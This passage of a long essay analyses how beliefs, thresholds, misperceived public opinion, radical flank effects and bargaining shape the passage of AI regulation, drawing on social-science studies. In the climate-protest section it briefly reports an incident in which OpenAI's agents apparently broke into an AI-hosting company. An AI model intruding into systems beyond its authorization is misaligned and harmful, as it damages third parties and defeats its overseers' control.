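In the 1950s economists asked whether anyone could publish a forecast that would still be right after people had reacted to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that this was possible in principle, as did Herbert Simon in an article on election forecasts the same year. Let b be the chance that people believe a bill has, and let f(b) be the chance it actually has once everyone has acted on that belief. The belief proves correct when

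b = f(b)

If f has no sudden jumps, at least one such belief exists. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(b) is at least b when b is 0 and at most b when b is 1. This means f(b) must equal b for some b from 0 to 1.

There may be several. Suppose that a licensing bill has a 5% chance if people believe its chance is 10% or less, because only its sponsor works on it. Above that, donors and allies gradually join in, and the real chance rises by 1.75 percentage points for each point of belief. It reaches 40% when people believe it is 30%, and further optimism adds nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

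People who believe the bill has a 5% chance are then right, but they would also be right if they all believed it had a 40% chance. The equation has a third solution at about 16.7%, which acts as a tipping point. If people start out believing the chance is 15%, the real chance is 13.8%. As they notice this and do less, it falls to 11.6%, then 7.7%, then 5%. If they start at 20%, the real chance is 22.5%, and it climbs to 26.9%, then 34.5%, then 40%. Two legislatures with the same rules and equally sympathetic members could therefore end up with very different chances of passing the same bill.

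A few defeats would hardly show whether a policy's chance of passing a legislature was 5% or 40%, since even three in a row are only about four times as likely at the lower chance.

On these numbers, a policy's feasibility also depends on who is advocating it. A party leader who can convince everyone that the bill has a 20% chance can eventually raise its real chance to 40%, if the session lasts long enough. For a small charity that nobody listens to, the bill's chance remains 5%.

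But beliefs can influence a bill's chances without trapping it. Suppose instead that the real chance is f(b) = 0.02 + 0.5b. The only belief that proves correct is then 4%. If advocates persuaded everyone that the chance was 20%, the real chance would rise to 12%, but people who noticed the gap would lower their estimates, and both would fall back towards 4%. For a low and a high belief both to be stable, the real chance has to rise faster than the belief over some range. People who blame pessimism for a bill's failure usually show at most that pessimism hurt the bill, not that it trapped it.

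If people's reactions to a forecast change abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a published forecast of 50% or more provokes an industry campaign that cuts the bill's chance to 20%, while a lower forecast leaves the industry complacent and the chance at 70%. Any published forecast would be wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of a whole economy, where a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

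### Ten legislators who agree

People often decide whether to support something by counting who already does. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only the first person riots. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

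The same arithmetic applies to ten legislators who all privately favour a bill. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must publicly support the bill before she will.

| Thresholds of the ten | How many support the bill publicly | If all ten had joined, would they all stay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | Yes |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0 | No |

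In Granovetter's model, a crowd stops growing when F(r) = r, where F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. This condition has the same form as b = f(b).

All ten legislators in the middle row would be content to support the bill together, but only one does. If a campaigner persuaded either member with a threshold of 2 to come forward after one colleague instead of two, the rest would follow. A pledge that takes effect only when all ten have signed would also work, because each signer would then have nine fellow supporters, and none needs more than nine.

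A joint pledge would not help the legislators in the bottom row. The most cautious one wants ten colleagues to join her but has only nine, so she stays out. That leaves eight colleagues for the member who wants nine, so she stays out too, and so on down to the boldest. Someone has to commit whatever the others do, and the total support depends on who it is. If the boldest member commits, nobody follows, because the next one wants two colleagues. If the most cautious member commits, the other nine follow in order. In general, when the member who wants k colleagues goes first, the total reaches k. This is a reason to seek support from legislators nobody expects to give it, although they are the hardest to win.

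Legislators can escape such traps more easily than a crowd can, because they talk to one another. Party whips count votes in advance by asking members privately what they would do. A whip who asked the ten members in the middle row would soon discover that the bill could pass. The model is therefore more persuasive for issues on which whips have not yet counted votes, or on which members won't tell them the truth.

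Suppose that the bill needs eight votes and three of the ten are immovably opposed. At most seven will vote for it, whatever they believe about one another. Advocates would have to weaken the bill until one opponent accepts it, defeat an opponent in an election, or change the rule that requires eight votes. An American president's veto creates the same problem on a larger scale.

### Support that people conceal

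Granovetter took people's preferences as given and asked how they combine to produce a group's behavior. In *Now Out of Never*, a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, the economist Timur Kuran added that people may lie about their preferences. Many citizens who disliked their communist governments publicly supported them out of fear. Because everyone else appeared loyal, hardly anyone knew how widespread the opposition was or how few protesters it would take to bring others out. Kuran argued that this is why the speed of the 1989 collapse surprised nearly everyone, including the dissidents.

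Politicians face milder pressures, but some say different things in private and in public, like the members of Congress who praised Soares and Yudkowsky's book only privately. If many are concealing concern about AI, a count of public supporters will underestimate how close a strong bill is to passing.

Hidden support is also easy to imagine, since no public statement can disprove it. A legislator may praise an advocate's proposal in private just to end the meeting pleasantly. Politicians can also hide opposition by praising a popular bill they dislike and letting it die in committee. Anonymous surveys are better evidence, and several have compared what people want with what others think they want.

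### How far people misjudge each other

*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports the best-known survey of this kind in the United States. The researchers asked a representative sample of 6,119 adults to estimate what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies. They compared the answers with polls that the same survey company had conducted that year using the same descriptions of the policies. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported each policy, but the average estimates were between 37% and 43%. Residents of every state underestimated support, as did Democrats, independents and Republicans. People judged opinion in their own state no more accurately than national opinion.

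Sparkman and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated support by more, which fits the common habit of assuming that other people agree with oneself. They also found larger errors among people who lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news, even after accounting for people's own politics. None of this explains why Democrats, most of whom supported the policies, also underestimated support by so much.

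The University of Bonn's *Global Climate Change Survey* found a similar gap across 125 countries. It asked nearly 130,000 people whether they would give 1% of their income each month to fight global warming. According to Our World in Data, 69% said yes, but on average people thought only 43% of their compatriots would, and the estimate was too low in every country. The economists who ran the survey told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that people might be misreading slow progress on climate change as a sign that others don't care. If so, past failure is producing pessimism that causes more failure, as in Merton's circle.

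Politicians make similar mistakes about their own voters. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 survey responses from American politicians in 2012 and 2014, mostly state-level legislators and candidates. The politicians estimated how many people in their districts agreed with various policies, and Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with a national survey of about 56,000 people. Politicians of both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, and Republicans overestimated by more. The largest error was on background checks for gun buyers.

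| Who made the estimate | Policy | Actual support | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public (Sparkman and colleagues) | Carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | 67% | 37% |
| American public (Sparkman and colleagues) | Renewable energy on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Public in 125 countries (Our World in Data) | Giving 1% of income to fight warming | 69% | 43% |
| State politicians (Broockman and Skovron) | Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
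| State politicians (Broockman and Skovron) | Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| State politicians (Broockman and Skovron) | Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| State politicians (Broockman and Skovron) | Letting police question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% |

The politicians knew roughly which districts were more liberal than others, but they placed nearly all of them too far to the right. Ignoring people who don't vote would not explain this error, because voters and non-voters had almost the same views on these issues. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians make it because they listen to the people who contact them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House representative. That difference did not exist in earlier decades, when politicians did not seem to make this error.

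Congressional aides do little better. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 offices in August 2016. Of these, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Aides in close races were generally no more accurate than those in safe seats. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and Democratic offices were somewhat overrepresented, but the respondents otherwise resembled congressional staff.

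Lobbying seems to contribute to these errors. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information judged their constituents' opinions less accurately. In an experiment within the survey, aides were more likely to think a letter represented their constituents' views if it came from a business than from ordinary residents. So an AI company that writes to Congress against a licensing bill might change an aide's idea of what voters think as well as her own view of the bill.

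Part of the gap may come from how people guess. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) points out that uncertain people tend to shift their guesses towards 50%, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities. This could explain the 48% estimate for background checks, but it can't fully explain the climate results, because a pull towards 50% should not lower an estimate from 67% to 37%.

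The figures for actual support may also be too high, because people might tell a pollster that they care about the climate to sound respectable. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Half of them see a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used this method in Germany and the United States and concluded that ordinary polls may miss some sceptics. The economists who ran the global survey also warned that willingness to give 1% of one's income does not translate directly into support for a particular policy.

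Even an accurate poll measures how many people agree with a policy, not how much they care. A senator who knows that 84% of her voters want background checks may still oppose them if she expects the other 16% to choose a candidate based on that issue alone. So a politician who knew exactly how many voters supported a policy might still act as she does now.

### Whether the same gap exists for AI

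A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared actual support for AI regulation with citizens' or legislators' estimates of it. The closest was *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European attitudes, which found that people's support for legal rules depended largely on whether they thought existing rules were adequate. It did not measure what people thought others' views were.

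The climate results don't show that legislators underestimate public support for AI rules, since people can overestimate or underestimate support depending on who they are. In the congressional survey, every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing President Obama's health care law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. In *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode, the political scientist Alexander Furnas described a similar bias among officials, lobbyists and journalists, who all thought the public agreed with them more than it did. Advocates of a moratorium probably share that bias.

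American polls show wide support for more AI regulation. In early 2026, 65% of respondents in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said too much. Nobody seems to have asked congressional aides to guess those figures, though such a study would be cheap and useful. It should also ask aides how many members of Congress would vote for a licensing bill if it came to the floor, because they might judge public opinion correctly but still misjudge how members would vote.

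### Whether correcting the belief changes behaviour

The best evidence that such a belief can be corrected comes from legislators. Broockman and Skovron cite several field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or the results of one local poll, changed how legislators voted. An advocate who believes that a senator misjudges public opinion in her state could pay for a good poll there and send her the results. The poll would have to describe the bill fairly and include its likely costs, or the senator's staff would have good reason to ignore it.

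Other corrections have had no effect. In the same Niskanen Center episode, the political scientist Adam Thal reported that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that learning the true figure did not change their opinions. Politicians may have chosen their economic policies for other reasons, whereas a legislator who wants to vote with her district can use a poll on the bill.

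People may respond more to hearing that a policy is unpopular than to hearing that it is popular. In an American experiment, researchers told randomly chosen people that a policy had a high or low level of public support, or that it had a high or low chance of passing. Hearing that few others supported a policy reduced people's own support for it, but hearing that many did had no effect, and neither did hearing about its chance of passing. This casts doubt on the idea that advocates can build public support for a bill by announcing that it is likely to pass. But the experiment measured what people thought of the policies, not how hard they would work for them. A donor may still like a bill but refuse to fund a campaign she thinks will lose.

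The global climate survey paper argues that most people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more to a common cause when they believe others are contributing. It also argues that correcting the misperception is more important than explaining it. Conditional cooperation is plausible for personal contributions, but a legislator who learns that others agree with her might also conclude that her support isn't needed.

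Merton doubted that information alone could break these circles. He thought educational campaigns were too slow to end racial prejudice, partly because many of the teachers shared it. His example of something that worked was deposit insurance, the American government's guarantee of people's savings. An average of 635 American banks suspended operations each year in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28 a year. Depositors no longer had to guess whether others would withdraw their money, because they would get their own back even if the bank failed.

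Inspection could do a similar job for an international moratorium on AI training. Suppose a government values a halt by both itself and its rival at 10, a race between them at 6, racing while the rival halts at 8, and halting while the rival races at 0. If p is the chance that the rival really will halt, the government prefers to halt when

10p > 8p + 6(1 − p)

which means that it has to be more than 75% confident in its rival. Now suppose that inspectors would detect cheating early enough for the government to resume training before it fell far behind, so that halting alone is worth 5. If nothing else changes, it needs to be only a little over 33% confident. Inspection would help even before it made the rival more trustworthy, because misplaced trust would cost less.

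If the government valued racing alone at 12 instead of 8, it would race whatever it believed about its rival, and reassurance would not stop it. Diplomats who say that governments are trapped by mutual suspicion assume that each would prefer a joint halt to winning the race. That may be true of only some governments, and one that would rather win has good reason to pretend it prefers a halt.

Conditional commitments also make it less risky to go first. Many treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them, so a country that ratifies early isn't bound while its rivals remain free. But a demanding condition can hold up a treaty indefinitely. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so.

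### When the argument holds and when it fails

An advocate who hears that a bill "cannot pass" can test whether pessimism is the real obstacle by privately asking uncommitted legislators whether they would vote for it if enough colleagues did. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, and 8 members support it publicly. If another 45 say they would vote for it as part of a majority, the bill is trapped by pessimism, as in the middle row of the table, and the advocate should work on a joint pledge or recruit an unexpected early sponsor. If only 20 say so, the bill has at most 28 votes, and she needs to persuade members on the merits, change the bill or wait for an election. Some members will say yes just to be polite, so a written pledge that binds them only once 51 have signed is a better test than a conversation.

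The argument also depends on whether extra effort would make much difference. If a committee chair can block the bill alone and has decided to do so, sponsors and donors who stay away are right that it won't pass, and donations would be wasted. The argument also fails if news that the bill's chances have improved mobilizes opponents more than supporters. AI companies can hire lobbyists within weeks, while a coalition of small charities may take a year to raise money. Advocates in that position might do better to win commitments quietly and announce them all at once.

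Beliefs also take time to change. Legislators who have watched five similar bills fail will need more than one poll to expect the sixth to succeed, and an advocate with a single session left may not have time to persuade them. But if enough members are willing and each is waiting for the others, as in Philbrook's story of advisers who won't speak first, a few commitments from respected colleagues could change expectations within weeks.

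This does not make it wise to exaggerate a bill's chances. If either a high or a low estimate could make itself true, a leader who announces the high one may turn out to be right, but she seldom knows that beforehand. If the bill's chances soon fall back to 4%, the donors she persuaded will remember what she told them and may trust her less.

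## Whether large and small demands help or harm each other

Legislators willing to act on AI still have to choose among the policies advocates offer, and one request can change how they see another. In the two-session example, the advocate's best plan depended partly on how a failed licensing bill would affect an audit law, and on how an audit law would affect licensing. Researchers have measured both kinds of effect, though mostly in other movements and on the general public.

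### How a large demand might affect a smaller one

Suppose one group calls for a ban on superintelligence while another asks for outside audits. Audits may look moderate next to a ban, which psychologists call a contrast effect. The ban might also work as an opening offer, so that settling for audits looks like a concession that deserves one in return. But legislators may instead decide that everyone who worries about AI is unreasonable and stop listening to the audit group too. Levin warned about this loss of credibility.

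In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines defines the radical flank effect as the harm or benefit that radical groups bring to the reputation and effectiveness of moderate ones. Outsiders decide who counts as radical, so a ban on superintelligence could seem extreme to a Senate committee and ordinary to voters.

Haines studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication that favours disruptive protest, he found that radical activity helped the moderates by leading white donors to give them more money. But donations alone can't show what caused what, since a group may turn to disruption because a moderate rival is already winning the public over.

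### Radical tactics and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change, designed to avoid this problem. Each participant read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either held marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

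| First group's tactics and demand | Support for the moderate animal group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics, moderate demand | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful tactics, radical demand | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demand | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demand | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 4 points out of 100 in the climate experiment and a quarter of a point out of 7 in the animal experiment. A radical demand had no detectable effect on that support in either experiment. It made people identify slightly more with the moderate group in the animal experiment, but this result did not recur in the climate experiment.

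So the best-known evidence for the radical flank effect gives little support for asking for a moratorium to make audits look moderate. AI campaigners are mostly radical in their demands, which they pursue through briefings, books and petitions. The experiments don't rule out a modest effect, though. Among the peaceful climate groups, the radical demand went with 1.75 points more support for the moderates. With about 414 people in each condition, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5.5.

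The group that made the radical demand lost a lot of support itself. In the animal experiment, its support was 2.53 out of 7, compared with 4.46 when it made the moderate demand. Radical tactics reduced its support by only about half as much.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because the public trusts a group's actions more than its stated goals. If so, legislators and their aides, who read proposals as part of their job, might react more strongly to demands than these participants did. The researchers also admit that their design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups, because they read about them in quick succession. Nobody in the experiment tried to convince participants that the groups were one campaign, as an industry lobbyist would.

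People may respond differently when they compare policies instead of groups. In six survey experiments in the United States, adding an extreme proposal to a debate made the mainstream policy on the same side look more centrist, and support for that policy rose. The extreme proposal did not seem to change where people stood on the issue. If this carries over to AI, a proposed ban could make an audit law easier to pass without making people want stricter rules.

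### Evidence from climate protests

Just Stop Oil, a British campaign against fossil fuels, provided a test outside the laboratory. For five days in November 2022, its members climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

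Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Climate Emergency Fund (2026), which pays for disruptive protest, presents this as evidence of the radical flank effect. But the COP27 climate summit took place in the same weeks, and there was no comparison group that missed the protests.

The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, but the link was weak. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point went with 0.09 points more support. That accounts for only about a third of the 0.06-point average rise in support. The summit may explain much of the rest. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, they became slightly less supportive, though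 this could easily have been chance.

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two further experiments. In the first, 485 people in Britain read invented news about a campaign over a university's catering, and the presence of a radical wing raised support for the moderates. In the second, on an American movement against fracking, the only effect of a radical wing was to lower support for the radicals.

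The largest experiment found no benefit to moderates. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, tested 8,001 people in France, nearly three times as many as Simpson's two experiments combined. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These reductions were larger for more extreme actions.

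Other experiments disagree about whether extreme protest hurts the cause or only the activists. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion, and found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes work by Nylund and colleagues, who found that the public turned against the activists but not against climate action. Their samples of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults were much smaller than the French one, so they could have missed a modest loss of support for climate action.

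None of these protest studies found that radical tactics raised support for climate policies in general, and the largest found that they lowered it. A moderate organisation can gain supporters without gaining support for its policies. After a colleague's protest, an AI group that wants an audit law passed should therefore care more about support for audits than about its own popularity.

Whether a demand for a ban sounds extreme also depends on what listeners know about AI. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, tested messages about AI in focus groups that summer. In the first round, participants thought catastrophic risks were conjecture. For the second round, the researchers replaced references to Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of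 the incident, many were horrified, and the warnings no longer seemed implausible to them. Focus groups can't reliably measure the size of such an effect, and these groups tested warnings rather than demands. But the results suggest that advocates can reduce the risk of contamination by explaining the evidence before they name the policy.

### Asking for more than one expects to get

Bargaining, unlike contrast, depends on the same person making both requests. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours, and about one in six agreed. When the researchers first asked other students to volunteer regularly at a detention centre for two years, everyone refused, but half then agreed to the zoo trip. This became known as the door-in-the-face technique.

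Cialdini thought people felt obliged to answer one concession with another, and two findings support him. When the researchers described the larger favour without asking for it, only a quarter of students agreed to the zoo trip, so contrast alone could not explain the result. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request.

The finding has held up better than many in social psychology. A German team made the same requests of 410 people at the University of Cologne 45 years later and found almost the same pattern, as team member Oliver Genschow explains in SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*.

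If legislators behaved like those students, an advocate could make a senator more likely to support an audit law by first asking her for a moratorium and being refused. Two organisations that split these requests would not get this benefit, because the group asking for the audit law would have conceded nothing. They would have to rely on the audit law seeming modest in contrast to the moratorium.

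A senator is also harder to persuade than a student approached by a stranger, because she knows that advocates often open high and she may lose donors or her seat over her vote. In legislative bargaining, a large demand usually needs some power behind it. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy law on the California ballot. Legislators passed a softer version within about a week, and he withdrew his own. They acted because they feared that voters would approve a law the legislature could hardly amend, not because they were returning a favour.

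Some writers think American politicians already rely too much on large opening demands. Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* argues that proposals such as closed borders and Medicare for All have not brought moderate reform any closer, and notes that Congress passes fewer laws than ever. Party conflict alone could explain that decline. Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* argues more narrowly that people should defend unpopular ideas they believe in but not promote unsound ones as a tactic. By that standard, an advocate can call for a moratorium if she really wants one, but if she does so only to get audits, she has to defend a policy she thinks is wrong, perhaps under questioning from someone who has studied it.

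### What a small measure does to a larger one

A law can create its own supporters, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces how Social Security helped turn older Americans from one of the least politically active age groups into one of the most active. The pension gave them a secure income, time for politics and a benefit to defend. When politicians threatened cuts in the 1980s, so many older people protested that most of the threats led to little change.

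An AI audit law would lack much of this, because its main benefit would be preventing an accident, which gives voters nothing tangible. Its most likely defenders are the auditors it pays, the officials who run it and companies that already comply and want their competitors to face the same costs. These groups would probably resist repeal, but they might also resist a licensing system that replaced audits with something else. The feedback that protects the first law may therefore not help the second.

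Economic benefits don't guarantee a law protection from repeal either. Most of the private investment that followed the Inflation Reduction Act went to districts with Republican representatives, and in 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal its energy tax credits too hastily. Nearly all of those still in the House in 2025 voted for the bill that ended many of the credits early. After three years, the new factories may not yet have had enough workers and owners who would defend the law.

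A weak measure can also make a strong one seem unnecessary. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments in which some participants could support only a carbon tax, while others could also support a nudge, a mild measure that leaves people free to choose. The nudge enrolled households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. Participants offered the nudge were less willing to support the tax. One experiment tested people involved in policymaking, who reacted the same way.

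The three researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem at little cost. When they told participants how small the nudge's effect would be, support for the tax recovered and support for the nudge did not fall. This is encouraging for advocates who follow Hutt's advice and state both programmes, because a legislator who is told plainly that audits would remove only part of the danger has less reason to think no further law is needed. But participants were judging written proposals, and a company that has lived with an audit law for five years may find licensing either less frightening or harder to justify.

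Polling on AI shows how much support a strong measure can lose when a milder one is available. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters by an organisation that campaigns for regulation. Asked to choose between an outright ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. So at least 42% of the sample chose a ban over no regulation but did not choose one over safety standards.

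Many voters may think standards are a better policy than a ban without having changed their minds about the danger. In that case, a ban looks popular only when there is no good alternative. The AI Policy Institute found that standards beat every alternative it offered, and that the option of no regulation always lost. Its poll cannot show whether a campaign for a ban makes people like standards more, because respondents chose between two policies without hearing a campaign. A better experiment would show a call for a ban to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then ask everyone about audits, and repeat the test in the other order. No published study seems to have done this for AI.

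Opponents can use the same pattern deliberately. The essay *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* points out that someone who wants to push a policy out of respectable debate can invent a milder one that makes it look radical. For example, an AI company that expects a licensing law might come out in support of voluntary reporting, and a senator who had considered licensing moderate would then see it as extreme. Advocates of licensing would have to respond quickly, perhaps by arguing that reporting leaves developers free to release whatever they like.

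### Animal advocacy

Advocates for farmed animals have made both large and small demands for decades. The Humane League and Mercy For Animals ask companies for limited changes, such as no longer buying eggs from caged hens. Direct Action Everywhere wants to end animal farming, and its members have entered farms and taken animals away. The legal scholar Gary Francione has long argued that reforms such as larger cages make people comfortable with eating animals and so delay the end of the practice.

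The limited requests have the clearer record. Cage-free hens rose from roughly 10% of the American laying flock in the mid-2010s to about 40% in 2024. One former employee of The Humane League credits much of the tangible progress for farmed animals to groups that asked for changes companies and officials would accept, but also thinks more radical groups may have done good overall.

Voters have approved modest reforms to animal farming but rejected larger demands. In 2018 about 63% of Californians voted for Proposition 12, which set minimum space for hens, pigs and calves. In 2024 a measure to ban large animal farms in Sonoma County, California, lost by about 85% to 15%, and a proposal to close Denver's slaughterhouse lost by nearly two to one. The defeats don't settle whether the campaigns were worthwhile, because their supporters also hoped to start a debate. But they give little support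 to the idea that years of successful reform had prepared voters for abolition.

Francione's fear is hard to test with national figures. Americans ate about as much meat per person after the cage-free campaigns as before. That could mean the reforms made people complacent, that they had no effect on demand for meat, or that cheap chicken offset a small reduction. In Simpson's animal experiment, reading about a group with radical tactics did not change people's willingness to eat less meat either. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* does not offer a way around this problem, but it brought animal advocates the work of Dasch and colleagues, whose first experiment opened with the environmental harm of animal products.

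Animal campaigns differ from AI campaigns in timing and enforcement. A hen that leaves a cage is better off even if animal farming continues for a century, so partial victories keep their value. An audit law may lose most of its value if developers later build systems that auditors can't assess. Animal groups can also win concessions from one company at a time by threatening it with bad publicity, while a single AI company that stopped training would mainly lose customers to competitors.

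### Whether legislators react as the public does

Legislators differ from survey participants in some ways that weaken the contrast between radical and moderate groups. They may hear from a radical group in March and a moderate one in June, and Simpson and colleagues expect people to lump groups together more when time passes between hearing from each. Legislators also hear from opponents who want them to see the groups as one. But legislators know more about each organisation than survey participants do, and can ask an audit group whether it supports a ban.

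Even if the effect carried over fully, the gain would be small. If contrast raised the audit law's chance in the two-session example from 40% to 44%, it would add 0.4 units of safety, the same as raising the chance of licensing by 0.4 percentage points. The main reason to run a licensing campaign is therefore to make licensing more likely. The losses could be larger than this gain, because a single committee chair who decides that AI advocates are cranks can block the audit law altogether.

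Protest can draw legislators' attention without changing what they want. The Climate Emergency Fund cites work by Susan Olzak and Sarah Soule linking environmental protests in the United States to more attention from legislators. That attention helps a bill only if legislators like what the bill proposes.

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian elected representatives television news reports of a protest, varying how large, united, committed and well behaved the crowd appeared. Large numbers and unity did most to bring the politicians closer to the protesters' position. The politicians were reacting to one demonstration rather than comparing rival lobby groups, but the result gives AI advocates a reason not to quarrel in public over audits and bans.

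## How often advocates have changed what can pass in other fields

Experiments can show how people react to a demand minutes after reading it, but changing a law usually takes years. Most of what people know about that slower process comes from campaigns that became famous by winning, so it is better to start with a set of issues that researchers picked without knowing how they would end.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

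Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed a sample of 98 American federal issues for four years each. To choose the issues, they drew organisations at random from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, with busier organisations more likely to be selected. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue she had dealt with most recently. The issues dated from 1999 to 2002 and ranged from trade with China to what Medicaid pays for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials.

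| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Most attempts to change policy failed, but about two thirds of the changes that did happen were significant. These changes had a large effect on the people they affected, and their advocates tended to get most or all of what they wanted. Baumgartner and colleagues think this is because officials have little attention to spare, so once they have made the effort to reopen a subject, they have little reason to make only small changes. In 2000, for example, Congress chose between permanent normal trade relations with China and the existing arrangement, and hardly considered anything in between.

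These results are some evidence against the ratchet argument that progress comes in small steps. But they don't show that asking for more works better, because nobody assigned large and small requests at random. Also, some of the biggest changes, including the new trade terms for China and the prescription drug benefit for older Americans, were presidents' own projects.

The table is also relevant to the two-session example, where the best order depended on whether a failed attempt raises the later chance of success. Of the 68 issues that had seen no change by the end of the first Congress, ten (15%) saw significant change in the next, compared with 17% of all issues in the first. So a stalled issue had, on average, about the same chance the second time. Some proposals may have gained from an early defeat while others suffered from it, and these effects could cancel out in the average. A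 new president also took office partway through the study, which may have affected the comparison.

Advocates' resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to the publisher's summary of the book, carried by Chicago Reference. One reason is that rich organisations attract rich opponents, so the two sides were fairly evenly matched on most issues. Citizen groups did better against business than would be expected from their budgets. Business faced coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations on 16 issues, and the coalitions won on seven.

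The president's position mattered much more. With other factors held constant, people trying to change a policy had a 24% chance of at least some success within two years if the administration was not defending the existing policy, and 6% if it was. When the administration pushed for change, the chance that the existing policy would survive two years fell from 88% to 29%. The president's influence may explain only part of these differences, since presidents prefer fights they expect to win.

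A writer for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, considered change on 40% of the issues an astonishing success rate, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. But the rate is probably lower for a proposal like a moratorium on AI training, because an issue could enter the sample only if a registered organisation was already working on it, and the boldest ideas often have no lobbyist. Advocates also need patience, since lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues had begun before the researchers' first two-year period and continued after it.

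### Same-sex marriage

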